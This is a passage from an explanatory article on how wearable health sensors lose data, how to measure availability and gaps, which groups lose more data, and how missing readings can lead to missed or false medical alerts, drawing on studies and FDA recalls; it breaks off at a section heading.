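# Keeping wearable health AI safe when sensors drop out

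## What wearable health AI does and why its signals break off

Wearable health AI is software that turns signals from a device on the body into a reading, an alert or an action. The device may be a watch, a ring, an adhesive patch or a glucose sensor, and the result may be a sleep score, a warning about high blood pressure, a vital sign on a nurse's screen or a drug dose. The software needs a steady supply of data, but the signal breaks off when people take watches off to charge them, patches peel or phones lose their Bluetooth connection.

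Wearable recordings usually have gaps. In *LSM-2*, a Google paper on training a model directly on incomplete data, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million day-long recordings from wearables and found that none was complete. On average, 49% of a day's values were missing, even after the team excluded days with more than 80% missing.

### From skin to decision

To read a pulse, the optical sensor on the back of a watch has to sit flat against the skin. A loose strap tilts the sensor or lifts it away, and sweat can do the same to a patch. Charging breaks contact altogether. Most Fitbits need an hour or two on the charger at least once a week, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, and some wearers then forget to put the device back on.

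The sensor itself can also fail or wear out. *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* (Van Der Donckt, Vandenbussche and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of polarisation in the electrodes that measure skin conductance. Xu and colleagues list deliberately switching sensors off to save battery among the causes of missing data, so some data loss is part of the product's design.

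Software on the device then filters the raw signal and calculates a reading from it. Many devices also compute a signal quality index, a score for whether a stretch of signal is clean enough to use, and discard any stretch that scores too low. A reading can therefore be lost at this stage even though the sensor was on the skin and working.

The surviving readings travel by radio, usually over Bluetooth to a phone or over Wi-Fi to a router. Distance, interference and flat batteries break this link. A device with memory can store a limited number of readings and send them later. Braem, Yavuz and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss*, studied 77 people with type 2 diabetes whose glucose sensors held up to eight hours of readings between manual synchronisations. Someone who synchronised at 11 p.m. and again at 8 a.m. would lose the first hour of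 the night, and the missing glucose values did cluster between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The phone app has to be running with the right permissions, and an operating system update can disrupt either. The reading then goes to the model, which may run on the watch, the phone or a remote server. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) describes software that filters the raw optical and movement signals, uses a neural network to extract features from them, and converts the features into a risk score in a further stage. The software drops scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold.

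A model failure is harder to notice than a radio failure, because a model trained on complete inputs may still produce an output when a sensor is missing, only a worse one. In Washington State University's *Researchers make up for missing data in wearable health monitoring sensors*, the engineer Ganapati Bhat gives a missed fall as the worst case. *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices*, a 2025 scoping review, found that the studies it covered had not addressed robustness to missing data.

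The final link is the alert or the action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received reports of diabetes alerts that users never received or heard. The FDA (2025) traced the problem to phone settings such as "do not disturb", apps that the phone had put into "deep sleep", earphones or car audio that changed the volume, and system updates that the medical app did not support.

When a value is missing at the end of this chain, it is hard to tell which step failed. In *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch*, Kouidri, Landais and colleagues (2026) put a chest patch on surgical patients and a Wi-Fi router in each patient's room. They expected a reading every five minutes from each of 90 patients, but 43.8% of the readings never arrived. The team had not monitored the data flow during the study, so they could only list possible causes: the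 patch detaching, the device rejecting poor signals, problems with the battery, router or cloud transfer, and patients walking out of range.

### The main sensors and what disturbs them

A natural disturbance is an unintended change in a sensor's signal caused by ordinary use, such as when the wearer moves, sweats, has cold skin or wears the strap loosely. The disturbances that affect a sensor most depend on its type.

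| Sensor | What it measures | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Photoplethysmography (PPG) | Blood pulsing under the skin, from reflected or transmitted light | Movement, especially with a loose strap or cold skin |
| Single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) | The heart's voltage between two points on the body | Muscle activity and poor electrode contact |
| Accelerometer | Movement of the body part that carries the device | Motion from outside, such as a car ride |
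| Skin temperature | Heat at the skin's surface | Room air, bedding, sunlight |
| Continuous glucose monitor (CGM) | Glucose in the fluid under the skin, every few minutes | Pressure, as when the wearer sleeps on the sensor |

PPG deserves the most attention because most watches and rings depend on it, and because its single optical signal yields several vital signs that can fail separately. Only a small fraction of the light pulses with the arteries, and calculating blood oxygen requires a clean signal from that fraction. Kouidri and colleagues saw the effect in their ward data, where 89.6% of 6,484 incomplete sets of readings lacked blood oxygen and only seven lacked pulse rate. A display can therefore show a healthy-looking pulse while the oxygen value, which may be the one that matters after surgery, is missing.

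An ECG on a watch usually requires the wearer to hold a finger against the case, so it records only on request, for half a minute at a time. Patches with adhesive electrodes record continuously. The accelerometer is the most robust of the five because it does not need skin contact, but this also means that a watch left on a bedside table produces a clean record that looks like someone lying still. Skin temperature helps to detect this because the reading falls when the watch comes off.

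### Dropout and three things that resemble it

Sensor dropout is the temporary loss of one or more sensor signals, for any reason. It leaves a gap in the record, a continuous stretch with no usable value from the affected sensor. Gaps range from seconds to days. *Using an Adult-Designed Wearable for Pediatric Monitoring* notes that interruptions of a few seconds are common even when the device is in its proper place.

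When a signal is noisy, data still arrive, but a disturbance has corrupted them. A wrong but plausible reading is harder to catch because there is no gap or visible noise. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* concerns certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that reported glucose below its true level. A wearer who believes a false low may eat sugar or skip insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, though such reports do not prove that the sensor caused each one. A phone can also silence an alert when the data and the model are both working correctly, and improving the sensor would not fix that.

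Design choices can move a problem from one of these categories to another. Strict filtering, for example, turns noise into dropout. In the chest patch study, fewer than 300 of some 36,000 measurement points were artifacts, but 43.8% of readings were missing. One suspected cause of the missing readings is that the device rejected poor signal, so the artifact count may be low partly because filtering replaced artifacts with gaps.

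The opposite conversion, from a missing measurement to an apparent reading, is more dangerous. The Fitbit trackers in the study by Braem and colleagues recorded a zero when they had no measurement. A heart rate of zero is obviously not a real reading, but zero steps might mean a missing tracker or a person sitting still. The team therefore treated steps as missing when heart rate was also zero, or when two hours passed without a step between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. The second rule would also wrongly discard data from someone who sat through a long film during those hours.

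### Why the reason for a gap matters

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin. Write Y_obs for the values that arrived, Y_mis for the values that did not, and R for the pattern of present and absent values. The three missingness mechanisms are then:

- Missing completely at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R). A radio fault that strikes at no particular time, whatever the wearer's state, is the everyday example. The surviving readings are a fair sample of all of them.
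- Missing at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs). The name is misleading, since the gaps follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on things the system has recorded. A watch that its owner charges every evening loses evening heart rates. The clock time is on record, so if some evenings do get through, an analyst can use them to correct for the rest.
- Missing not at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) still depends on Y_mis. A patch detaches because the patient is thrashing. The violent movement and fast pulse that it would have recorded are the very reason it recorded nothing.

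The mechanism depends on what else the system was measuring, so a designer has some influence over it. If the thrashing patient also wears a wristband that keeps working, the wristband records the movement, and the gap in the patch's data is closer to missing at random.

The mechanism is harder to determine from the data. In *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data*, Mobley, Gittner and colleagues (2026) gave Garmin watches to 300 women in Kampala for five days and lost about 30% of nights. A standard statistical test ruled out missing completely at random. A model using recorded variables also predicted the missing nights moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team concluded that the data were consistent with missing at random. That is a fair reading, but they had chosen it as the default in advance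 and did not test for missing not at random. If some women took the watch off because they were sleeping badly, the test and the model could have given much the same results.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues noticed that people in their headache study wore the wristband less during headaches. One participant's data were available 44% of the time overall and 39% of the time during attacks. The difference is small and comes from one person, but the researchers most wanted data from the attacks.

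Imputation, the replacement of missing values with estimates, is much safer under the first two mechanisms than under the third, where the remaining data can be misleading. A system can also use graceful degradation, which means losing function in planned, limited and visible steps as inputs disappear. For example, a watch might stop showing its oxygen reading, tell the user, and keep showing pulse rate. A fallback mode is the reduced operation a device switches to when data it needs are missing.

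FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance for devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor feedback. It defines fallback more narrowly, as a mode the device enters because it has detected a fault. A sensor that reports a false but believable number will therefore not trigger fallback.

### The same gap at different stakes

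How much a two-hour gap in sensor data matters depends on what a person or an automated system was about to do with the data.

Tracking wellness trends such as steps, sleep, stress and recovery is the lowest-stakes use of wearable health AI. A survey cited in TechTarget's *Looser FDA rules for wearables may add to provider burdens* found that 35% of US adults used healthcare wearables in 2023, with fitness and weight management among the main reasons. Two missing hours of data make a day's total too low or a sleep score less reliable, and the user is annoyed or doesn't notice. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) leaves low-risk products of this kind largely unregulated. They are allowed to suggest that a professional evaluation could help, provided they do not name a disease, apply a clinical threshold or give ongoing alerts to manage a condition.

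Some notifications go further and send the wearer to a doctor. Apple offers one for possible hypertension, which the FDA treats as a medical feature because it names a condition. Losing two hours of data barely affects a 30-day average, but repeated gaps can distort it. Someone who removes the watch for every stressful shift may lose the hours when their blood pressure is highest, making the average misleadingly low. Even with good data, the absence of a notification is weak evidence that blood pressure is normal. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives the feature's sensitivity as 41.2%, which means it misses more than half of people with high blood pressure, and its specificity as 92.3%. A wearer who gets an alert is told to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor, but a wearer whose hypertension is missed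 gets no prompt to check.

Staff on general surgical wards usually check vital signs every 8 to 12 hours, and a wearable patch is meant to catch deterioration between checks. A two-hour gap in the patch's data can hide the start of that deterioration. Kouidri and colleagues cite a pilot study of the patch they studied, worn after day surgery, in which every participant had at least one such gap. A patient whose patch has stopped sending data is arguably no worse off than a patient without one, unless staff have come to rely on the patch and check on the patient less often. Their own study can't show whether staff do this, because nobody used the live display, and the patch's European approval covered continuous monitoring but not alarms.

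Automatic dosing systems may tolerate a gap in sensor data of only minutes, because the controller has to keep dosing or stop during the gap, and either can cause harm. The FDA's examples include anaesthesia machines, ventilators that adjust oxygen based on a blood oxygen reading, and insulin pumps linked to glucose monitors. Relying on an old reading can lead to too much drug or too little. The designer also can't assume that a person will take over smoothly. The FDA warns that automation can make users complacent and less aware of the patient's state, so they may have stopped paying attention some time before the sensor fails.

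## Measuring how much data is lost, when and for whom

To judge whether its device loses too much data, a team needs to know how long the gaps last and which users have them, as well as the percentage of data missing. The percentage alone isn't enough because the same gap can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

### Deciding what should have arrived

Data availability is the share of intended monitoring time for which a usable value exists, so the team first has to define the intended time, ideally before looking at the data. For a ward patch, it might run from when a nurse applies the patch until discharge. For a sleep tracker, it might be every night of the study. Counting only the time people wore the device is convenient, but it leaves out everyone who refused it or took it off early. The count can reasonably exclude hours when the product switches a sensor off by design,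 as long as nothing relies on that sensor during those hours.

The team also has to know how many readings to expect. In *The Validation and Accuracy of Wearable Heart Rate Trackers in Children*, a software bug in one monitor, the CardioWatch, cut its night-time recording from once a second to once a minute for the last nine participants. Measured against the original rate, those children seemed to have lost 36% to 40% of their data, and the researchers left them out of the calculation. The other children lost 2.5% on average. The study also used a sensor shirt, the Hexoskin, which shows 70 beats per minute or the last known heart rate whenever it has no measurement, so the researchers could not calculate its data loss. Teams may therefore want to ask manufacturers what a device records when it has no measurement.

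If the intended time is T minutes and the gaps last L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ minutes, then availability is

A = 1 − (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / T

The team should calculate this for each sensor and each person separately before averaging anything.

### Why gap lengths matter

Availability depends only on the total length of the gaps. An availability of 90% over a day leaves 144 minutes missing, which could be 144 one-minute gaps or one gap of 2.4 hours. On a surgical ward the single long gap is worse, because a patient can deteriorate considerably in that time, while staff would miss very little during scattered one-minute gaps.

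For other uses, the short gaps do more damage. Heart rate variability, the small differences in timing between beats, needs a nearly continuous signal, and researchers often calculate it over five-minute windows, of which a day has 288. If one missing minute spoils a window, 144 scattered gaps can spoil half the day's windows, while the single long gap spoils about 30. Losses on this scale are common enough to matter. *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* excluded 15 of its 31 participants because their watches had captured less than 70% of the expected beat-interval data.

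Gaps in real wearable data vary widely in length, even for one wearer. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2026) measured every gap in the training portion of a Garmin recording from one person with epilepsy.

| Signal | Number of gaps | Median gap (minutes) | 90% of gaps no longer than (minutes) | Longest gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
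| Blood oxygen | 12,928 | 1 | 3 | 4,389 |
| Breathing rate | 5,368 | 2 | 7 | 1,496 |
| Heart rate | 162 | 25 | 155 | 1,492 |
| Steps | 37 | 56 | 212 | 236 |

In one Garmin user's data, the typical gap in the oxygen signal lasted a minute and the longest lasted three days. Across signals, the longest quarter of gaps accounted for 61% to 89% of all missing time. Plotting gap lengths twice, once by the number of gaps and once by the minutes they contribute, helps because a plot of counts alone would make the oxygen gaps look like brief interruptions. One person's figures shouldn't be read as typical of Garmin users, but any team can run the same analysis on its own data.

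Goodman and colleagues also checked which signals disappeared together. Whenever heart rate was missing, so were the intervals between beats, because both come from the same optical sensor. Oxygen readings often disappeared alone, and heart rate was missing only about 30% of the time that oxygen was missing. When the accelerometer data stopped, almost everything else stopped too. A designer who plans to use one signal as a backup for another should check this overlap first.

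In some groups, the typical gap is a whole day. *Clinical and Demographic Determinants of Adherence to Digital Monitoring in Cirrhosis* found that people with liver disease wore their device fully on a median of 65.6% of eligible days, but on days with any data, the median non-wear time was only 26 minutes. For this group, a reminder to put the device on in the morning would probably recover more data than a better sensor.

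### Four wearables on a hospital ward

The COSMIC-19 study applied several of these measures to 48 adult patients with confirmed or suspected Covid-19 at Manchester Royal Infirmary (Wilson, Parker and colleagues, 2025, *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*). The patients could wear a chest patch for heart and breathing rate, an armpit patch for temperature, a finger probe for blood oxygen and an arm cuff for blood pressure. The cuff took a reading every hour or two, and the other sensors every minute. Researchers watched a dashboard for disconnections, reviewed each patient's data at least once a day, and visited patients to replace batteries or reattach sensors.

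| Signal | Median completeness per patient (range for the middle half) | Pooled completeness | Patients with no gap over 4 hours in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and breathing rate | 84% (64–96%) | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| Temperature | 98% (80–100%) | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| Blood oxygen | 72% (62–87%) | 68.6% | 81.5% |
| Blood pressure | 36% (16–48%) | 38.4% | 65.5% |

The pooled figures add up everyone's wear time, so patients who wore a sensor for longer count for more. The medians describe the patient in the middle and can hide much lower figures for other patients. The median for temperature was 98%, but a quarter of patients had 80% or less. The lower end of the range is usually more useful for judging safety.

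All the completeness figures are shares of the time each patient wore the sensor, from the first valid reading to the last. This makes the blood pressure cuff in particular look more reliable than it was. Fifteen patients never wore it and another 22 asked to have it removed, so it collected only 82 patient-days of wear, against 204 for the oxygen probe. If the hospital had intended to monitor blood pressure for the same 204 days, the cuff's availability would fall from 38% to about 15%. The gap-free shares have a similar weakness because they come from a survival analysis, which stops following patients once they take a sensor off for good. A patient who abandoned the chest patch after three hours therefore doesn't count as having had a gap.

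An algorithm that needs several signals at once will have less usable data than any row of the table suggests. Over the same period, the chest patch, temperature patch and oxygen probe had pooled completeness of 81.2%, 92.1% and 68.6%, so all three could have been working together for anything from 42% to 69% of the time, depending on how much their gaps overlapped. On the ward, there were 613 occasions when wearable and nurse readings existed together for heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen. Also requiring blood pressure, which came from a weak sensor, reduced that number to 31.

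In the chest patch study by Kouidri and colleagues, nobody monitored the data flow, and 43.8% of readings never arrived. Daily upkeep may explain part of the difference from COSMIC-19, although the devices and patients also differed. A ward without a research team to reattach sensors may not match the Manchester figures.

The alerts were unreliable even though data availability was good. Wilson and colleagues used the 613 complete sets to calculate a partial version of NEWS2, the score that UK hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. It adds points for each vital sign outside the normal range, and at this hospital a score of 5 would typically trigger an alert to the ward doctors. Scores from the wearable readings reached 5 on 262 occasions, and 225 of those alerts (86%) were false when judged against the nurses' readings. Of the 92 alerts at the higher threshold of 7, 82 were false.

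The values themselves caused this, not gaps, because the analysis included only moments when all four vital signs were present. On the ward, the wearable oxygen reading averaged 2.8 percentage points below the nurses' reading, and only about a third of pairs agreed to within 2 points. A low oxygen value adds points to the score, so the errors pushed patients towards an alert. Nurses' readings have errors too, and the researchers suggest that wearables may sometimes better reflect a patient's condition when nobody is watching. Still, closing every gap in this system would have produced more false alerts unless the readings also became more accurate.

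### When a gap counts as non-wear

A watch that sends no heart rate for an hour may be on a charger, or it may be on a wrist and failing to get a signal. Researchers often use the length of the gap to tell the two apart, but their cutoffs vary widely. *Using an Adult-Designed Wearable for Pediatric Monitoring* treats any heart-rate gap longer than 2 minutes as non-wear. It cites one adult Fitbit study that set the limit at 60 minutes and another that accepted a day as valid despite an interruption of up to 90 minutes. The rule can also differ between devices in the same study. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior* counts any minute without a heart rate as non-wear on a Fitbit, but requires 60 consecutive minutes of zero activity on a movement sensor worn by the same people.

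The choice of rule matters most when a team reports completeness as a share of time worn. On a hypothetical day with thirty one-minute gaps, one 50-minute gap and one 75-minute gap, the watch has 1,285 minutes of data whichever rule the team uses.

| Gaps that count as non-wear | Time "worn" (minutes) | Completeness while worn | Availability over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 minutes | 1,315 | 97.7% | 89.2% |
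| 60 minutes or more | 1,365 | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| Over 90 minutes | 1,440 | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The strictest rule gives the highest completeness because it counts long device failures as time when the device wasn't worn. Availability over the intended 24 hours doesn't change. Reporting completeness and availability along with the cut-off lets readers see this effect.

The paediatric tutorial tested its choice of a 2-minute limit by trying limits from 1 to 5 minutes on its 16 children. Average weekly wear time changed only from 100.8 to 101.8 hours, so the rule is robust to small adjustments. The test provides little evidence about a limit of 60 or 90 minutes, which would change how a long shower or a battery charge is classified.

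Many studies then discard whole days with too little wear. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for AI models trained on wearable data, keeps only days with at least 12 hours. *Use of Wearable Technology for Measuring and Characterizing Sedentary Behavior* (Wales, Hinchliffe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of people with cognitive impairment and found daily minimums of 8 to 24 hours. Only 11 of the 17 studies reported checking for non-wear.

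Requiring a minimum wear time can remove far more data from ill people than from healthy ones. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) used data from 11,901 Fitbit owners in All of Us, a large US research programme. The common rule of requiring at least 10 hours of wear per day excluded 74.4% of days from people with major depression and 20.9% from the comparison group. Part of that difference may come from how the study measured wear time, which it counted as the number of hours with at least one recorded step. By this measure, someone who spends a day in bed with the watch on looks much like someone who isn't wearing it, and days in bed are not rare in severe depression. Lowering the minimum didn't remove the problem, as wear time differed between the groups at every threshold from 1 to 10 hours.

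### Looking for patterns in the gaps

Once the team has recorded the gaps, it can plot the share of missing data against any information the system still has, such as the time of day or the number of days since the person started. Checking for a link with activity is harder if the movement sensor stops along with the other sensors. The readings just before the gap are then the best available clue to what the person was doing.

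Xu and colleagues saw more missing data between midnight and 6 a.m., which they attribute to people taking the device off to sleep. But individuals can differ a lot from the average. In *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025), adolescents and young adults with cancer differed in when they wore their devices. The researchers suspect that some people are more likely to put one on for exercise. If so, the recorded hours would make these people look more active than they are.

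Gaps also tend to grow over time. In the cirrhosis study, the odds of a participant wearing the device for a full week fell by about 11% each week, and by 180 days 48% of eligible participants had stopped collecting data. A two-week pilot would have missed most of this data loss.

People sometimes lose more data when they are ill, but not always. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to recharge their devices when symptoms were minimal. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* found the opposite. Activity data were missing 11.4% of the time when participants had symptoms and 15.1% when they were well. The difference was much larger for daily mood ratings, which were missing 7.8% of the time with symptoms and 24.2% without.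 Treating missing data as a general sign of relapse would have been a mistake with these patients.

### What a test of the mechanism can settle

Plots can suggest why data go missing, and some researchers follow them with formal tests to learn whether gaps occur completely at random, depend only on recorded data, or depend on the missing values themselves. Mobley and colleagues tried this on the sleep data from their Garmin study in Kampala, where 455 of 1,495 nights were missing.

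The share of missing data rose from 22% on the first night to 47% on the fifth, and 48 women were missing only the fifth night. The watch's battery lasts about five days, so flat batteries are a likely cause. The team also ran Little's test, which groups people by which of their values are missing and compares the averages of the values that remain. If data were missing completely at random, those averages should differ only by chance. They differed by more than that (χ² = 969 with 587 degrees of freedom, P < .001).

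The team then used two models, a regression and a random forest, to predict which nights would have missing data. The predictors were the night's number, the woman's household and work situation, and whether the watch had recorded heart rate the day before. Both models allowed for similarity between nights from the same woman. In the regression, the odds of missing data rose by 29% with each further night and were nearly twice as high for women with a job. The team took the results of both models as support for the data being missing at random.

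The predictions were weaker than that conclusion suggests. The random forest identified 30% of the missing nights and the regression only 12%. The regression classified 70% of all nights correctly, but guessing "recorded" every time would do as well. Factors that neither model included, such as the number of children, could explain much of the loss. Women without children lost 27% of nights and women with three lost 72%, although the second figure is based on only 25 nights.

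Thirty-seven women had no sleep data at all, but 28 of their watches had recorded both heart rate and activity on at least one day. These women may have worn the watch by day and taken it off at night. Only three women in the study reported removing it, but the project paid participants for wearing it, so some may not have reported taking it off.

If nights are missing because the wearer slept badly, no test on the tracker's records could reveal it. Suppose a tracker records 70 nights out of 100, averaging 7 hours' sleep. If the 30 missing nights also averaged 7 hours, the true average is 7. If they averaged 4 hours, it is 6.1. The tracker's file can be identical in both cases, so any test gives the same result. Mobley and colleagues acknowledge that their models can also perform better than chance when data are missing not at random, though they consider this less likely.

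A sleep diary or a second device may provide evidence about some of the missing nights, and Mobley and colleagues recommend collecting self-reported sleep. Without such evidence, a team can still recalculate its result under several assumptions about the missing values and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Who loses more data

Average data loss can look acceptable even when the device often has no data for some groups of users. Evidence on which groups are affected is patchy, and much of it comes from small studies.

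Motor impairment can make a device hard to use. *Next‐Generation Brain Health Monitoring Enabled by Integrated Wearable AI Infrastructure* (Masrur, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with advanced Parkinson's disease may be unable to fasten a strap when medication is wearing off, so the worst periods go unrecorded. These gaps aren't inevitable, as two groups of people with Parkinson's cited in the review wore a wrist device for a median of 21 to 22 hours a day over two to three years. They had comfortable devices and staff who monitored compliance and offered help.

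Cognitive impairment seems to reduce usable data more for some devices than for others. In *Longitudinal Remote Sleep and Cognitive Research in Older Adults*, people with Alzheimer's disease provided usable wristband data on an average of 50 of 56 nights, people with Lewy body disease on 52, and people without either on 54. The groups differed more on a finger oximeter worn for two nights. Recordings succeeded on both nights for 60% of the Alzheimer's group, 63% of the Lewy body group and 83% of the comparison group. Each patient group had at most 10 people. Only about a third of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, so less willing or less able patients may well provide less usable data.

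How much data children lose may depend as much on the setting as on their age. The 16 children with obesity in the paediatric tutorial wore a Fitbit for 69% of daytime hours and 46% of night-time hours over a week. The children with heart disease who wore the CardioWatch alongside a portable ECG recorder lost only 2.5% of their data. The Fitbit gaps mostly reflect children taking the device off, while the CardioWatch loss is closer to the sensor's own failure rate. Neither study compared children with adults.

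In the All of Us data, Fitbit wear increased with age, income and education, and men wore their devices on slightly more days than women. Everyone in that sample already owned a Fitbit and 81% were white and non-Hispanic, so the differences could be larger for a product given to a broader population.

Skin pigmentation can affect optical sensors because melanin absorbs some of the green light that most watches use. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) measured skin colour with an instrument rather than a visual scale, and recorded 28 healthy adults at rest, while cycling and during recovery. The ten participants with dark skin (36% of the sample) accounted for 50% of the unexplained missing data on an Apple Watch and 85% on a SlateSafety armband, but 33% on a Garmin.

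Unexplained losses were about 2% of all data on the Apple Watch and the Garmin, so the Apple disparity affects few readings. On the SlateSafety armband, they were 20%. If everyone contributed equal recording time, the armband lost nearly half the data from participants with dark skin and about 5% from the rest. Only ten participants had dark skin, so one or two bad recordings could account for much of the difference. The result still deserves a larger study, especially because the company sells the armband for monitoring workers' safety. When the armband produced a reading, darker skin added only about one beat per minute of error, so an accuracy test that ignored missing values would have found almost nothing wrong.

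## Tracing how a lost signal can harm someone

A gap in the data harms someone only if it changes what a person or a machine does next. To find the dangerous gaps, a team can write out how each hazard leads from a technical cause, to what the device shows, to what the user concludes, to an injury.

Suppose a glucose sensor's transmitter fails at 11 p.m. and the app stops receiving values without sounding an alert. The wearer goes to sleep believing an alarm will wake them if their glucose drops. It drops at 2 a.m., nobody wakes, and the wearer has a seizure. A sturdier transmitter or an alarm for lost data could have prevented the seizure, but a more accurate glucose algorithm would have made no difference.

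It helps to build the chains from both ends. Starting from causes, such as a flat battery, turns up failures that engineers already know about, while starting from harms, such as untreated low blood sugar, turns up more of the failures that involve phones, habits and staffing. One cause can also start several chains. When a Bluetooth link drops, one app may go quiet, another may keep showing the last reading, and a third may record a zero.

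| Failure mode | What the device does | What the user concludes | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event missed in silence | Stops measuring without a warning | Monitoring continues | Nobody treats the event |
| Old value shown as current | Keeps or replays an earlier reading | This is the value now | Wrong dose, or a fall that goes unnoticed |
| Gap read as a value | Turns a missing reading into a normal or abnormal one | The patient is well, or is ill | Missed illness or needless treatment |
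| Alert that never arrives | Detects the event but fails to tell anyone | Nothing has happened | Late treatment |
| False reassurance | Gives no alert, for whatever reason | No alert means no problem | Skipped checks, ignored symptoms |

### Events missed in silence

A design error in two Dexcom glucose apps, G7 and ONE+, produced a chain much like the one above. According to the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction*, when a transmitter failed, the app ended the session and showed a "Start Sensor" or "No active sensor" screen, but it did not sound the "Sensor Failed" alert. Users had to look at the phone to see that something was wrong, which they could not do while asleep. Dexcom notified customers in July 2025 and made an update compulsory. The FDA put the correction in its most serious class even though nobody had reported an injury. The lack of reports is only weak evidence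 that nobody was harmed, since someone who became ill overnight may never learn that the app had stopped.

A short calculation shows how much protection such gaps remove. To catch an event, the system needs data at the time and a detector that recognises the event:

P(caught) = P(data present | event) × P(detected | event and data present)

Accuracy reported on clean recordings overstates the protection that patients get. For example, a detector might have 90% sensitivity when data are present and run on a device with 72% availability, about what the oxygen probe achieved for the median patient in COSMIC-19. If gaps are independent of events, the system catches 0.90 × 0.72 = 65% of events. If availability falls to 50% during events, perhaps because distressed patients pull at the sensor, it catches 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. Out of 20 events, a hospital relying on the test on clean recordings would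 expect two misses, but the system would miss about seven in the first case and eleven in the second.

*From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviews 32 studies of wearable monitoring in hospitals, one of which found data losses of about 6% to 38% depending on the device. If gaps occur independently of events, the same 90% detector would catch 85% of events on the device that loses the least data and 56% on the device that loses the most. Better algorithms can't make up for the missing data. At 72% availability, even a perfect detector would catch only 72% of events, whereas the original detector would catch 81% if availability rose to 90%.

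Overall availability will not show a drop during events. If events take up 1% of monitoring time, a device with 72.2% availability the rest of the time and 50% during events still averages 72%. The team has to measure availability around the events, using medical records or a second device to determine when they happened.

The calculation also treats an event as a single moment. A fever that lasts all day will outlast many short gaps, so the system may only detect it late, but it can miss a brief pause in the heartbeat entirely if the pause falls within a gap. Sensitivity may also be lower than 90% just before and after a gap, because the movement that caused the gap can corrupt nearby readings.

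### Old numbers and invented ones

The 2025 Dexcom correction applied to versions 2.8 and earlier of the G7 app. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) describes a different defect in the iPhone versions that followed, 2.9.0 to 2.11.2. A low-priority file check blocked the part of the software that processed glucose values. Readings could queue up while the app ran in the background, and when the user opened it, the display flickered through the old values before showing the current one. Alerts could also arrive late. Some iPhone users who made the compulsory update may therefore have gone from silent gaps to outdated readings.

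An old value is more dangerous when the true value can change quickly. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a reading of 100 that appears 20 minutes late hides a current value of 60, below the usual threshold of 70 for a low. The sensor adds its own delay because it measures the fluid around cells instead of blood. WTOP (2026) puts that lag at up to 15 minutes.

Keeping the last value for a while can still be reasonable. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) carried blood pressure readings forward for up to 60 minutes because their cuff took only one reading an hour. The same rule applied to glucose could hide an entire episode of severely low blood sugar.

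Other devices and programs fill gaps with unmeasured values. The sensor shirt, for example, shows a healthy pulse of 70 beats per minute when it has no measurement. Software for early warning scores can do something similar if it gives a missing vital sign zero points, the score for a normal one. Under NEWS2, an oxygen saturation of 91% adds three points on the standard scale. A patient with that saturation and three points from other signs should score 6, enough to trigger an alert set at 5. If the oxygen reading is missing and the software counts it as normal, the patient scores 3, which is too low to trigger that alert.

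Sensor errors can also make a well person look ill. Sleeping on a glucose sensor presses fluid away from its tip, so the reading drops even though blood glucose has not. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a frequent cause of nuisance alarms.

Trividia's True Metrix glucose meters are finger-prick devices, not wearables, but they are a clear example of confusing a missing reading with a dangerous one. They show the code E-5 both for glucose above 600 mg/dL, which can be an emergency, and for a faulty test strip. A user who assumes the strip is faulty may delay urgent care. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues safety alert on Trividia blood glucose monitors*, the company ties the problem to 114 serious injuries and one death over 12 years. FDA's *Early Alert* now tells users with symptoms of high glucose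 to seek medical attention immediately and users without symptoms to retest with a new strip. The code still has both meanings, so safety depends on users remembering these instructions.

### Alerts that never reach anyone

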